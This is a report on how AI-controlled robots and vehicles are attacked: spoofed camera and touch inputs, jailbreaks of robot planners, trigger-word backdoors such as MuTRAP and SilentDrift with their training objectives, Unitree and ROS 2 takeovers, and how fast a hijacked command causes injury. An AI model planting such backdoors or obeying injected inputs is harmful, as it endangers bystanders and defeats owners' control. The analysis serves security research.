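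Printed text can mislead a robot even if it contains no instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an attack on a household robot that fetches objects. Its detector outlines each object in view and gives it a name. Another model, CLIP, then compares the outlined image with the name of the object the robot is looking for. CLIP turns the image and the name into two lists of numbers, v and w, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

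similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, CLIP's answer replaces the detector's. A sticker with the word "cup" on it can push the score over the threshold and make the robot pick up the wrong object. A visitor could place the sticker in seconds and would only have to guess what kind of object the household asks for.

An attacker can also stop a robot by speaking short phrases that sound like safety warnings, as Steinberg and Gal (2026) describe in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. If a robot always obeys such warnings, any passer-by can stop it. Designing the robot to ignore strangers would prevent this, but it could then injure someone when a warning is real.

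### False sensor signals

The note on the shelf is really there, and the camera reports it accurately. In a sensor attack, the measurement itself is wrong.

One way to falsify a camera's view is to print a pattern that a person would take for decoration. The attacker computes the pattern much as he would compute a string of gibberish for a VLA, except that he changes the image instead of the instruction:

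max over δ of π_θ(a* | o + δ, l)

δ is the pattern's change to the picture. Li and colleagues identify the visual encoder, the part of a VLA that converts images into numbers, as the main entry point for such patterns. Developers usually take the encoder from a general-purpose model, often one like CLIP, and alter it little or not at all. An attacker can therefore probably test patterns on a public copy of the encoder, even if the rest of the robot's model is secret.

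A pattern that fools a model in a stored image may fail in a warehouse. Liu and colleagues point out that its effect depends on the camera's angle and distance, the lighting, and any objects blocking the view. Samarakoon and colleagues cite 2018 research in which patterns on real stop signs fooled image classifiers. Controlling a robot arm is harder than making a classifier mislabel one sign, because the pattern has to mislead the arm's model over many successive images for the arm to complete the attacker's movement.

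Outdoor vehicles and ships face a similar problem with satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time a radio signal takes to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a counterfeit signal that arrives a millionth of a second late makes the satellite seem 300 metres farther away. By adjusting several counterfeit signals together, an attacker can gradually shift the computed position away from the true one. The receiver reports no fault, and the vehicle steers using the false position.

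An attacker can also falsify a robot's sense of touch. *PhantomTac* (2026) describes an attack on robot hands that use magnetic touch sensors. The attacker sticks a tag containing an array of thin magnets onto a parcel, near where the robot will grip it. The tag can be as small as 1.44 square centimetres and can pass for a trademark or a QR code. The attacker needs only brief access to the parcel and no access to the robot, and can be far away when the robot picks the parcel up.

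The tag does its damage through the feedback loop. Suppose that the controller wants to grip with a force F*, that the true force is F, and that the tag's magnetic field adds a constant error b to the reading. The sensor then reports F + b. The controller adjusts its grip until the reading equals the target:

F + b = F*, so F = F* − b

With a target of 10 newtons and a sensor error of +4, the true grip settles at 6 newtons, and a heavy box may slip. With an error of −4, it settles at 14 newtons and may crush the contents. These numbers are invented, and a real tag's effect would change as the fingers moved. Feedback normally corrects mistakes, but it gives no protection when the sensor is wrong, and a controller that holds its target more accurately will also reproduce the attacker's error more accurately.

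### Backdoors

All these attacks take place while the robot is at work. A backdoor attack starts earlier, during training.

MuTRAP, an attack presented by a Binghamton University group at the robotics conference IROS 2026, exploits a common way of adapting language models to robots. A company leaves a large general model unchanged on a central server and trains only a small extra set of numbers, called a soft prompt, for its own kind of work. The robot sends this soft prompt to the server with every instruction. The attacker either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or trains the soft prompt himself, without touching the central model or the robot.

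Al Nahian and colleagues train the soft prompt on two kinds of example at once. In simplified form, they look for the soft prompt P that minimises

L(F(P, x), y) + L(F(P, x + τ), y′)

averaged over the training examples. F is the unchanged central model, x is an order, y is the correct plan, τ is the trigger and y′ is the harmful plan. L measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The first term keeps the robot's ordinary work accurate, and the second ties the trigger to the harmful plan.

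Researchers tested seven open language models on household tasks such as making coffee, using two triggers for each model. With a trigger in the order, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the plans were free of the harmful steps. The scores with a trigger slightly overstate the attack's success, because a plan earned partial credit for each of three steps: finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. Many harmless plans include the first two. Even at the lowest score, 97.3%, at least about 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

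An owner would be unlikely to notice the backdoor in ordinary use. When the researchers ran normal plans from five of the models in VirtualHome, a household simulator, the compromised versions did slightly better on average than the clean ones. But poorly chosen triggers can reveal the attack. With ten hand-picked triggers, a model produced the harmful plan in response to unrelated words up to 71.6% of the time. The team's method of computing the triggers cut this to 2.5%.

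The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a model hand. According to Popular Science, someone asked the robot to take an apple to a cutting board and cut it, and added a two-letter trigger at the end of the request. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and cut the model hand instead. The conference paper gives a made-up seven-letter word as the trigger for its robot demonstration, so the researchers may have filmed more than one version. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* also shows the robot completing a normal task with the same compromised planner. These recordings show that a real machine can carry out such a plan, but they don't give a success rate.

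The attacker must corrupt the model's training and get the trigger into an order. Corrupting the training may be easier. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a member of the team, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. Getting the trigger into an order is harder if only the warehouse's supervisor gives orders, since a nonsense word in her request would look odd.

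An attacker can use a situation in the robot's surroundings, instead of a word, to trigger a backdoor. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors of this kind in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*. Their attack had success rates from just over 65% up to 90%, without any intrusion into the running system. Al Nahian and colleagues classify the work as an attack on virtual agents, with no real robot involved.

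### From a harmful answer to a harmful movement

Huang and colleagues stress that to cause physical harm, a model must not only accept a harmful request but also answer with a valid series of commands that the robot's software accepts and its body can perform. If an attacker gets the warehouse robot's planner to output a plan to throw a bin at a worker, the plan fails at once if the robot has no throwing function. Even with one, the bin may be too heavy or the worker out of range.

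The probability of physical harm is therefore a product of several probabilities:

P(harm) = P(agrees) × P(valid commands) × P(robot completes them) × P(someone is hurt)

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that the model agrees in 90% of cases, that half of its answers are valid, that the robot completes 80% of those and that a quarter of the completed movements hurt someone. The result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.09, or 9%. The figures are invented, but they show how a headline rate of 90% can shrink on the way to the motors.

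The formula omits cases in which the model refuses in words but still produces the harmful commands. Huang and colleagues explain that BadRobot's second attack exploits these cases. Someone who read only the reply would count them as refusals, so attack success rates based on text can be too low as well as too high.

The main experiments differ in how far along this chain they counted a success.

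| Experiment | Result | What counted as success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins | 35 of 35 | A dangerous driving plan in text | Recorded video, no car |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal | 35 of 35 | Actions that served the harmful task | Real robot |
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | 35 of 35 | The robot physically performed the requested action | Real robot |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | 5% to 29%, depending on the model | A written plan that matched the note | Photographs of a real table |
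| Al Nahian and colleagues, seven models | 97% to 100% | The share of harmful steps in a written plan | Text only |
| Al Nahian and colleagues, robot arm | Demonstration, no rate | The robot cut a model hand | Real robot |

None of these rows gives both a text-level rate and a physical rate for the same robot and the same requests, so they don't show how often an attack that works in text also works on the robot. The equal scores for Dolphins and the Go2 are weak evidence that text-level success carries over, because RoboPAIR searches specifically for answers that a robot can run. PAIR, which does not, succeeded only 5 times out of 35 on the Jackal, and Robey and colleagues attribute this to errors in how its answers used the robot's functions.

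The gap between text and movement is therefore a better defence against a careless attacker than an informed one. The Binghamton group chose harmful plans that the robot could carry out in its kitchen, and RoboPAIR starts with a list of the robot's own functions. Anyone who can buy the same robot can learn much of this in advance. The attacker still does not control the situation at the moment of the attack, such as whether a worker is within reach, or whether something other than the model checks the command. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model for such checks, but an attacker might try to mislead that model too.

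## How are robots and vehicles taken over through ordinary software flaws?

Like an office printer, an AI controller runs on a computer with a set-up procedure, passwords, updates and network connections. An intruder who takes over that computer can send his own commands to the motors or replace the model, so he doesn't have to mislead it. In the formula for physical harm, P(agrees) then no longer matters, and P(valid commands) rises because the intruder writes the commands himself.

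Most of the flaws that make this possible are familiar from other computers. Carmakers met them years before humanoid robots went on sale.

### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway in St Louis. They switched on the wipers and the radio, then disabled the accelerator, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, away from the highway, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

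The Jeep had no AI controller. Its entertainment system was connected to the mobile internet, and one of the system's services accepted outside commands without a password. A chip linked the entertainment system to the car's internal network, but the chip's software could only read messages on that network, so the researchers replaced that software with a version that could also send them. The chip accepted the new software because it did not check who had written it. The brakes and transmission then acted on the researchers' commands because messages on the internal network carried no proof of who had sent them.

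Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a USB stick with corrected software. Sprint, the mobile operator, blocked the connection the researchers had used, which also protected cars whose owners never installed the update.

### Messages between a robot's parts

Robots also have internal networks, over which their programs exchange messages many times a second. Many developers handle this messaging with ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a collection of tools and software libraries. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) lists warehouse robots from Clearpath and Fetch Robotics, NASA's VIPER rover and the self-driving software Autoware as systems that use it.

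In ROS 2, a program publishes messages under a named topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. The warehouse robot's planner might publish wheel speeds under a topic that the motor software subscribes to. ROS 2 delivers these messages through a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that, by default, DDS lets any program on the network join without proving its identity. An intruder who reaches that network can therefore publish wheel speeds too, and the motor software cannot distinguish them from the planner's.

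SROS2, a set of security tools, closes much of this gap. It gives each program a certificate that proves its identity, limits which topics the program may use and encrypts the messages. But developers have to switch it on. A program with authentication enabled communicates only with others that have it, so a robot maker who adds it late has to convert every component, including those from suppliers.

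*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that even with SROS2, programs reveal identifiers and topic names when they first look for one another, and an eavesdropper can use these to work out how the robot's software is structured. *Seeing is Not Believing* points out that a certificate does not show that a reading is true. If someone sticks a magnetic tag on a parcel and the touch sensor gives a false reading, that reading will still arrive encrypted and with a valid certificate.

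Robot owners need to detect the intrusions they can't prevent. *Securing Swarms* (2025) finds little research on detecting intrusions in ROS 2, partly because researchers have few datasets of such attacks.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that programs on the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree, exchanged unencrypted DDS messages. Anyone on the same local network could collect the robot's video, sound and laser scans by reading these messages.

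*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed a way to take over the G1 robot with five messages. The robot has an AI chatbot with a function for uploading reference material. This function barely checked the names of the files it received, so Laflamme could place a program in a folder that another part of the robot trusted, and that part then ran it. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10. The chatbot's language model had nothing to do with the flaw, which can also occur in a poorly written upload page on a website.

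### UniPwn

The best-documented takeover of a commercial humanoid exploits its Wi-Fi set-up. A new robot has no internet connection, so its owner uses a phone to send it the name and password of a local network over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that a stranger could use this link to take complete control of several Unitree models. They published the attack, called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

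Unitree had encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but every robot used the same key, stored in its software. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to guess. Once someone has extracted the key from one robot, however, there is only one value left to try on all the others. The key's effective strength is then

log₂ 1 = 0 bits

The robot also checked whether the phone belonged to an authorised user. The check was only for a fixed word encrypted with the same key, so anyone with the key could pass it. Makris had already posted the keys online in July.

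UniPwn let an attacker do far more than change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, because the robot passed the network name and password to a script without checking them for hidden commands. The script ran any such commands as root, the account with unlimited authority over a computer. Whoever has root can watch through the cameras, replace the AI model and switch off safety checks. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also secretly block the owner from installing new software.

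The shared key and the insecure script were separate faults. The Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) advisory *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) notes that fixing the authentication would block this attack, but any authorised user could still become root. For example, a warehouse worker with permission to change the Wi-Fi could rewrite the robot's software.

A hijacked robot has a Bluetooth radio of its own, and it can use the same attack on any vulnerable Unitree robot in range without further help from the attacker. In ideal conditions the number of hijacked robots doubles at every step. If each robot took over one more every five minutes, the number after t minutes would be

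N(t) = 2^(t/5)

and a fleet of 1,000 would fall in about 50 minutes, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The five minutes are invented, and a real outbreak would slow down as the hijacked robots ran out of new ones nearby. Distance between buildings might stop it, except that these robots can walk. AHA! imagines an attacker who takes over a robot during a hostage situation and walks it towards others. The earlier calculation of a flaw shared by 1,000 machines assumed that an attacker could reach them all, and this kind of spread is one way to do so.

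Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree answered on 20 July that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates did not repair the flaw. The two statements may both be accurate if Unitree had finished the repair but not yet released it.

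Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to disable Bluetooth in the meantime and connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that an owner would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. Makris says that police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, ignored his attempts to warn them.

It is hard to say whether Unitree was more careless than its competitors. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the G1's security as the most mature they have observed in commercial robotics, but their own findings make this hard to accept at face value. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no secrets written into its software, yet the same paper describes two sets of keys written into it. Mayoral-Vilches also founded a company that sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in how secure the industry appears.

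Unitree's robots get more attention partly because researchers can afford them. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that DARKNAVY, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, took control of a robot dog from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, in an hour. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, explains that about 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and that such robots often ship with remote login and low-level motor control left open for developers. Carmakers usually close these functions before a car goes on sale.

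### Updates and repairs

Manufacturers repair flaws by sending out new software, so an attacker who can forge an update has a way into every robot that accepts it. The usual protection is a digital signature. The maker computes a signature σ from the update m using a secret key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key:

σ = Sign(secret key, m)

Verify(public key, m, σ) = true or false

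The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it from a robot. If updates are protected by encryption alone, an attacker who obtains the key can decrypt a genuine update, change it and encrypt it again.

Unitree's updates had a weakness of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that attackers could obtain the key material protecting the updates and make altered versions that the robots would trust. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree offered on 26 February 2026. At that time nobody had publicly documented a way to install a false update without the owner's knowledge, so this route is weaker than UniPwn. An attacker would probably need to trick the owner into installing the update or get hold of the robot before delivery.

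By mid-2026, the G1 had a more careful Bluetooth design that encrypted the robot's key so that only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. Laflamme got around this too, in a second attack that Paganini describes. The robot sent the encrypted key to any nearby device that requested it, and Unitree's servers decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings. He gained root access, or full control of the system, through a buffer overflow, a decades-old type of flaw in which a program writes an overlong message past the end of the memory reserved for it.

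This attack could also spread from robot to robot. Laflamme tried it on two G1s in one room, so it is unclear how far it would spread through a real fleet.

Unitree handled the disclosure much better than it had in 2025. Between 1 July and 6 August 2026 it added the missing ownership check to its servers, and it paid Laflamme $5,000 for his two attacks. He called the collaboration close to ideal. A fix on the company's servers protects every robot at once, as Sprint's block did for the Jeeps.

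The flaws inside the robot take longer to remove. As of 27 August, an owner could still obtain the key to their own G1, and nobody had verified a software version that fixed the remaining problems, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). A stranger can no longer get the key to someone else's robot this way, but an employee with access to a company's Unitree account may still be able to get the keys to the company's whole fleet.

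### Remote links

An attacker has to be near a robot to reach it over Bluetooth, but a flaw in an online service can expose robots anywhere. The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, contained an undocumented remote-access service. In 2025, researchers found that outsiders could use it to locate robots around the world and watch through their cameras without logging in (Recorded Future, 2026). Outsiders could also take full control of a robot if its owner had never changed the default password. Unitree denied planting a backdoor. In a statement carried by TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it called the problem a vulnerability and said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's service.

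Attackers can also target the record of who owns a robot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), an audit that found ten serious flaws in the Go2 and its supporting services, reports that an attacker could claim a robot that was new or had just been reset. The attacker could also take a robot from its owner by replaying the messages that release it from an account.

Researchers from DARKNAVY found that the hand-held remote control for Unitree's G1 robot communicates by unencrypted radio, and that the main obstacle to an intruder is a two-byte value, according to heise online's *39C3*. Two bytes allow only 65,536 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. The team used this weakness to control a G1 they had never touched. Unitree replied that it could fix the flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so robots already sold will keep it.

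The G1 also sends data on its battery, joints and software to servers every five minutes, and it reconnects within seconds if the link drops. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* states that researchers found the robot sending audio and video too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who measured the traffic, say their limited inspection could not confirm this.

The researchers also tested whether a hijacked robot could help an attacker reach the manufacturer's servers. They ran an AI hacking program on the G1's computer, and it mapped the connections to Unitree's servers and prepared to log in with the robot's credentials. The servers rejected anonymous logins, and the researchers stopped before trying the credentials, so the test does not show that the attack would have succeeded. If it had, an attacker might have been able to use one hijacked robot to reach many others.

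### From a spoken sentence to full control

An attacker can combine ordinary software flaws with the attacks on models described earlier. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao of DARKNAVY did this to a Unitree humanoid robot and presented it in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. The robot uses a language model to interpret voice commands. *Skynet Starter Kit* explains that the team got the model to run commands on the robot's computer as root with one spoken or typed sentence.

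RoboPAIR could only make a robot misuse its available functions, such as walking or sitting down. DARKNAVY's sentence gave the team full control of the robot's computer, because Unitree's software let the model's output reach the operating system with unrestricted permissions. If the model could have called only a few movement functions, the sentence might still have worked on it, but with much less effect.

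Qu and Xu also gave a demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, in late 2025. They took over a robot with a spoken command and used it to infect others, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* adds that the second robot was not connected to the network and was infected within minutes over short-range wireless. Both accounts are second-hand, and the team's own summary of its Hamburg talk mentions the spoken command but not the infection of a second robot. The spread is plausible, since UniPwn worked the same way. This kind of spread means that disconnecting a robot from the internet does not protect it if its short-range radio stays on.

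Qiao watched Qu take control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to command the motors directly. A person holding the remote control therefore could not stop the robot. In a recording shown in Hamburg, the team made a robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword.

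In the Hamburg talk's broadest claim, Qu and colleagues say that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service completed a path to full control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. heise online reports their estimate that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s. If both are right, the flaw could have exposed far more robots than a Bluetooth attack that has to spread from one machine to the next. Demonstrations of that kind of spread involved only a handful of machines.

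### Injuries

Researchers staged all these takeovers, but intruders have also hijacked robots in people's homes. In May 2024 they took over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers, and made one of the machines chase a family's dog.

Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a person's foot at an unnamed company, and that a robot dog had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Qiao's report does not attribute either incident to hacking, but both incidents show that commercial robots can hurt people when control fails. This makes Laflamme's warning about the G1 credible. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and he notes that an intruder could disable its collision detection.

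Counts of injuries from hijacked robots are probably too low, because a takeover can look like a malfunction, as the Maroochy takeover did at first. An intruder with root access to a robot can also delete its logs, so investigators may have nothing to examine unless the owner keeps a copy elsewhere.

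## How fast does a hijacked command become a physical accident?

A hijacked car on a motorway can leave its lane in less than a second, too fast for almost anyone to prevent a crash. A large water tank with a jammed inlet valve may take hours to overflow, so an operator who notices the rising water can still stop the overflow.

### Preparation time and time to harm

Preparation time runs from when an attacker starts work on a target until they can give a harmful command. Time to harm runs from that command until it injures someone or breaks something. The two are easy to confuse, but an attack that took a year to prepare may leave its victims only minutes to react.

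In the Aurora generator test of 2007, US government researchers destroyed a generator by remote command. The test took almost a year to plan and three minutes to run, according to Waltman's *Aurora*. A real attacker would probably have needed less time to prepare, because the researchers also had to install a generator and get approval for the test. Perry Pederson, who led the project, writes in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that the hack was "fairly trivial" for someone with the engineering background and access to a substation's equipment. Discovering the weakness, however, took a team of engineers a lot of work.

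Later attackers can reuse such work. Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) describes a 2016 demonstration by the security company Mission Secure. Its team knew little about power grids or the relays that protect them, yet soon took complete control of a modern relay. Preparation time for a known weakness therefore tends to fall. Attacking an unusual target still requires detailed knowledge, as it did for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Time to harm depends mainly on masses, speeds and temperatures, so it does not shrink as attackers gain experience, although they can choose to attack when it is shortest.

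An attacker's preparation also gives defenders a chance to respond. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, points out that a protective relay would have alerted the grid operator when someone gained access to its programming. An operator who acts on that alert can use the time the attacker still needs to prepare, instead of having only the time between the harmful command and the damage.

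### The condition for rescue

Once the attacker has given the command, a rescue succeeds only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_respond < t_danger

Here t_danger is the time the process takes to become dangerous. The first three terms are the times for noticing the problem, choosing a response and carrying it out. The third includes the machine's own delay, because a car keeps moving after someone brakes and a large valve may take many seconds to close.

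Suppose an attacker makes a driverless car ignore a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), and a remote supervisor needs two seconds to notice the lorry, decide to stop and send the command. In that time the car covers 30 × 2 = 60 metres, which leaves 40. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

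so the car hits the lorry at √(30² − 2 × 7 × 40) ≈ 18 metres a second, or 66 km/h. An automatic brake that reacted in 0.2 seconds would use up only 6 metres and stop the car with about 30 metres to spare.

A false steering command leaves even less time. A car 2 metres wide, centred in a 3.7-metre lane, has 0.85 metres of room on each side. If it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it crosses the line after √(2 × 0.85 / 3) ≈ 0.75 seconds, before the supervisor has sent anything.

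### Robot arms and safe distances

Factories have long dealt with this problem by converting time into distance. ISO 13855, an international standard, sets how far from a machine a light barrier or similar device must be so that the machine stops before a person reaches it. In the notation of its 2010 edition, the formula is

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time from detection until the machine stops. C is an allowance for how far a person can reach past the device before it reacts. The standard value of K is 1,600 millimetres a second for a walking person and 2,000 for a hand reaching in at close range. C is 850 millimetres for a coarse light barrier that could miss an outstretched arm, and can be zero for a fine one that detects a finger.

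The table applies the walking speed and the coarse barrier to a robot arm with invented stopping times.

| What happens | T | K × T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier stops the arm at its normal speed | 0.5 s | 800 mm | 1,650 mm |
| The barrier stops the arm after an attacker has raised its speed | 0.8 s | 1,280 mm | 2,130 mm |
| A supervisor sees the person and presses a stop button | 2.4 s | 3,840 mm | 4,690 mm |

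The second row shows how a hijacking can defeat a barrier that still works. Engineers measure T with the arm at a known speed and load, then fix the barrier in place. If the attacker makes the arm move faster, the arm takes longer to stop, but the barrier is still 1,650 millimetres from the arm when it should be 2,130. In the third row, the supervisor would need a clear space of almost five metres around the arm, which few factories could spare.

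The formula also assumes the danger stays in one place. A warehouse robot moving at one metre a second can travel up to half a metre towards the person during a half-second stop, and a hijacker can steer it towards someone who is standing still.

### Chemical processes and alarms

Operators at chemical plants usually have more time to respond. Safety engineers define the process safety time as the interval between a failure and the dangerous event it would cause if nothing intervened. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to finish responding in what remains of that interval. A common rule of thumb counts the response as protection only if the operator has at least ten minutes, and companies often require 20 or 30 if someone has to walk to a valve and turn it by hand.

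The process safety time can be much shorter than it first appears. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 80°C, sounds an alarm at 90°C and becomes uncontrollable at 120°C. An attacker turns off its cooling, and the temperature begins to rise by one degree a minute. If that rate held steady, the process safety time would be 40 minutes, with 30 left after the alarm.

But many reactions release heat faster as they get hotter, with the rate roughly doubling every ten degrees. The first ten degrees then take 7.2 minutes, and the next three steps take 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9 minutes. The reactor becomes uncontrollable after 13.5 minutes, only 6.3 minutes after the alarm. The operator might still save the reactor, but a safety engineer who follows the ten-minute rule would not count on it. If the attacker has also moved the alarm limit to 110°C, the operator has 54 seconds to respond.

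### The Aurora generator test

The Aurora test measured how long a hijacked command takes to cause a physical accident on real equipment. The Idaho National Laboratory ran the test for the US Department of Homeland Security on 4 March 2007, according to a departmental report that Dale Peterson (2014) quotes. The target was a 27-ton diesel generator connected to a power grid through a circuit breaker.

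A generator on an alternating-current grid has to turn in step with the grid. When the breaker opens, the generator can speed up or slow down, and it soon falls out of step. If the breaker then closes, the grid forces the generator back into step almost instantly. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) reports that researchers used a laptop to open and close the breaker this way and needed no malware.

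They repeated it more than a dozen times. Zeller reports that each impact visibly jolted the machine, with twisting forces up to five times normal, and that pieces flew off the coupling between the engine and the generator. White smoke then filled the room. The impacts destroyed the coupling and damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders, according to Control Global's *Kinetic cyberattacks damage equipment*. The engine was beyond repair, and its owner sold it for scrap.

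A real attack would probably take less than the test's three minutes, because the researchers stopped between impacts to assess the damage. The rubber coupling also absorbed some of the shock. Without a rubber coupling, a single impact could ruin a generator's engine.

Each individual impact was far too quick for a person to prevent. Zeller explains that ordinary generator protection takes about 15 cycles of the alternating current to act. The American grid runs at 60 cycles a second, so this is

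15 / 60 = 0.25 seconds

and the attack opens and closes the breaker within that gap. A synchronism check, which blocks the breaker from closing while the two sides are out of step, can respond within three cycles, or 0.05 seconds.

Specialists disagree about whether this faster check was working. Zeller says that the researchers disabled it as part of the simulated attack, and that the generator lacked other obvious protection, such as a vibration switch. GE Digital Energy, another supplier of relays, also describes the test as having no synchronism check. But Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* says that nobody disabled any such relay, and Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* says that vibration sensors were also on.

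Both sides had something at stake. Zeller worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, whose relays were supposed to prevent this kind of damage, while the Power Magazine article came from people involved in a programme to install extra hardware against it. Zeller does concede that if the attacker operates a breaker elsewhere on the grid, a synchronism check at the generator will measure no difference, because the generator and the equipment around it drift out of step with the rest of the grid together. Ordinary protection could therefore be enabled and still miss the attack.

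A person watching the generator might have had time to act between impacts. However, *Misconceptions about Aurora* reports that the grid operator knew about the test and still saw no effect on the grid until the generator was destroyed. He was watching the wrong measurements, so the time to detect the attack (t_detect) was longer than the attack itself. Replacing large equipment of this kind can take 9 to 18 months or more, according to *18 years later*.

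### Slow processes

Large stores of water or heat give operators more time. A cylindrical tank 20 metres across has a surface of about 314 square metres. If an attacker makes the pumps deliver 100 cubic metres an hour too much, the water rises by about 32 centimetres an hour, and a tank with two metres of free space overflows after a little more than six hours.

A heating network works similarly, because the buildings it serves store heat. If the heating stops, the indoor temperature falls towards the outdoor temperature along a curve, and the time it takes to reach some lower limit is

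t = τ × ln[(T_in − T_out) / (T_limit − T_out)]

where τ describes how well the building holds its heat. For a solid building with τ = 50 hours, an indoor temperature of 20°C and an outdoor temperature of −10°C, it takes 50 × ln(30/25) ≈ 9 hours to cool to 15°C. A lightly built house would cool much sooner, and hours are little comfort if the attacker has ruined a boiler that takes weeks to replace.

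A large electricity grid is slow in one sense only. Its spinning generators store energy, which briefly covers a shortfall and limits how quickly the frequency falls:

rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × P)

f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, P is the total capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that capacity. In a European grid at 50 Hz with 300 gigawatts running and H = 5 seconds, the loss of one gigawatt lowers the frequency by about 0.017 Hz a second. It would take a minute to fall by 1 Hz, roughly where automatic systems in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers, and reserve power would normally respond well before then.

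If an attacker instead exploited a shared flaw to shut down 30 gigawatts at once, the same fall would take two seconds. The grid's size protects it much less from losing many plants simultaneously than from losing one.

### Small errors that add up

Some attacks are gradual by design. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for VLAs that makes a robot arm miss its target through a series of tiny movement errors.

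Many VLAs output a batch of movements from a single look at the scene. The robot then carries out the batch, called a chunk, without using its camera to correct the course. Each movement is relative to the last position:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ

where x is the position and u is the movement. If the backdoor adds an error δ to every movement, the errors add up over a chunk of K steps:

drift = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_K₋₁

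An error of one millimetre per step adds up to five centimetres over 50 steps, enough to miss a bin's handle. If the model received a new observation after every step, it could detect and correct the error.

A sudden shift of one millimetre per step could still alert software that watches for jerky motion. Xu and colleagues therefore increase the error along a smooth curve:

S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³

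where τ runs from 0 to 1 over the attack. The curve starts flat, so the arm veers off without a jolt. Its average height is one half, which means that an error that peaks at one millimetre per step adds up to about 2.5 centimetres over 50 steps. The trigger appears only during the arm's final approach to an object, when little time remains for a correction.

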